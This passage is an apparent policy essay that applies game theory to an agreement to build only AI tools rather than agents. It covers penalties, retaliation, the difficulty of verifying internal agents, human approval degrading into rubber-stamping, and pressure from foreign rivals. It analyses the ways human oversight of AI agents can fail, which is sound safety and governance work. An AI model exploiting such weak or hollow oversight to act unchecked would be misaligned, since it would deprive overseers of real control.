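Each company earns 10 if both sell only tools and 7 if both switch to agents, because the two agents then compete for the same customers and cause costly accidents. Yet each company earns more with agents whatever its rival does. Each would therefore have an incentive to break a promise to sell only tools, even though both would be better off if they kept it.

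A regulator could make the promise stable with an expected penalty of more than 4, which is what a company gains by switching to agents while its rival keeps to tools. The fine has to exceed 8 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 40 if they catch a tenth. Better tools would reduce the necessary penalty. If they lowered the income of a company that was alone in selling agents from 14 to 11, an expected penalty just above 1 would be enough as long as the rival kept to tools. The quality of a non-agentic design therefore affects how politically feasible it is to require it, as well as how useful it is to its users.

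Without a regulator, the threat of retaliation might keep both companies to the agreement. A company that secretly switches earns 4 more per quarter until its rival notices and switches too, and from then on it earns 3 less than under the agreement. If each company values a quarter's profit at 90% of the same profit one quarter earlier, cheating is profitable only if the rival takes at least six quarters to notice.

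Retaliation works only if the rival can catch up. Anthropic warns that whoever continues developing AI while others pause could take the lead. If agents speed up AI research, a company that used them in secret for a year might stay ahead permanently, and its rival couldn't punish it by switching to agents later. Inspectors would then have to find violations before the violator gained such a lead.

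Verifying an agreement to build only tools would be difficult. Anthropic notes that developers can conceal training much more easily than governments can conceal missile silos, and that the equipment used for training has many other uses. A restriction to tools could be even harder to verify than a pause in training. Inspectors checking a pause could look for large amounts of computing, but a tool and an agent may run the same model on the same computers and differ only in a short scaffold.

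Inspectors could easily recognise an agent sold to the public, because they could buy it and see whether it sends messages or spends money. Agents that a company uses only internally would be much harder to find. A ban on selling agents would therefore leave companies free to use them for AI research, which may be where agents give the largest advantage over rivals.

Outside inspectors would need access to a company's internal systems. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations about the same access as its own risk staff, partly so they can check its figures on agents. This is the right kind of access, but the arrangement is voluntary, so the company can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient.

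A rule would also have to specify what counts as human control. If it only required a person's approval, companies could comply by having people approve everything. Someone who approves 500 plans in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Gwern sees signs of this in the American military, where a shortage of drone pilots and the pace of operations are slowly turning the people in charge into rubber stamps. Regulators could limit the number of decisions per reviewer and insert known errors to check whether reviewers catch them.

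The approval would have to come before the action. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and attempts to reverse an agent's actions may fail when the consequences are irreversible. It adds that effective oversight can be expensive enough to remove the main attraction of agents, their ability to work alone. A rule restricting AI systems to tools would remove that attraction on purpose, so the companies with the most to gain from agents would have good reason to oppose it.

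Rivals outside the agreement are the hardest problem. In the example, a company that keeps to tools while a foreign rival sells agents earns 4, but would earn 7 if it switched to agents. An expected penalty above 3 would still keep it from switching, but its government might abandon the rule as the company fell behind. *From AGI to ASI* warns that developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and that military and economic competition has tended to favour states that adopt powerful technologies. Governments could ban the sale of agents in their markets, wherever the agents were built. This would protect local companies at home, but it wouldn't affect foreign armies or research laboratories.

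Anthropic states that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that pausing alone would mainly change who leads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same position in the company's share filing, and the claim that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over building AI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which, according to the filing, must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. If even such a company won't slow down alone, others probably won't either. But the argument also suits a company that wants to continue, so governments shouldn't treat it as proof that restraint is impossible.

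Countries have verified compliance with agreements on dangerous technologies before. Anthropic cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but notes that such verification systems took decades to build. It adds that a pause would need clear conditions for starting and ending, and someone to settle disputes. An agreement to build only tools, not agents, would have the same requirements.

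A narrow restriction would be easier to maintain than a general one. It could allow driverless taxis and trading programs, which act within small domains, and cover only general systems that can do advanced research or break into computers. Companies would give up less profit by complying, and inspectors would have fewer systems to examine. But the restricted systems are also the ones companies and governments would be most tempted to build in secret.
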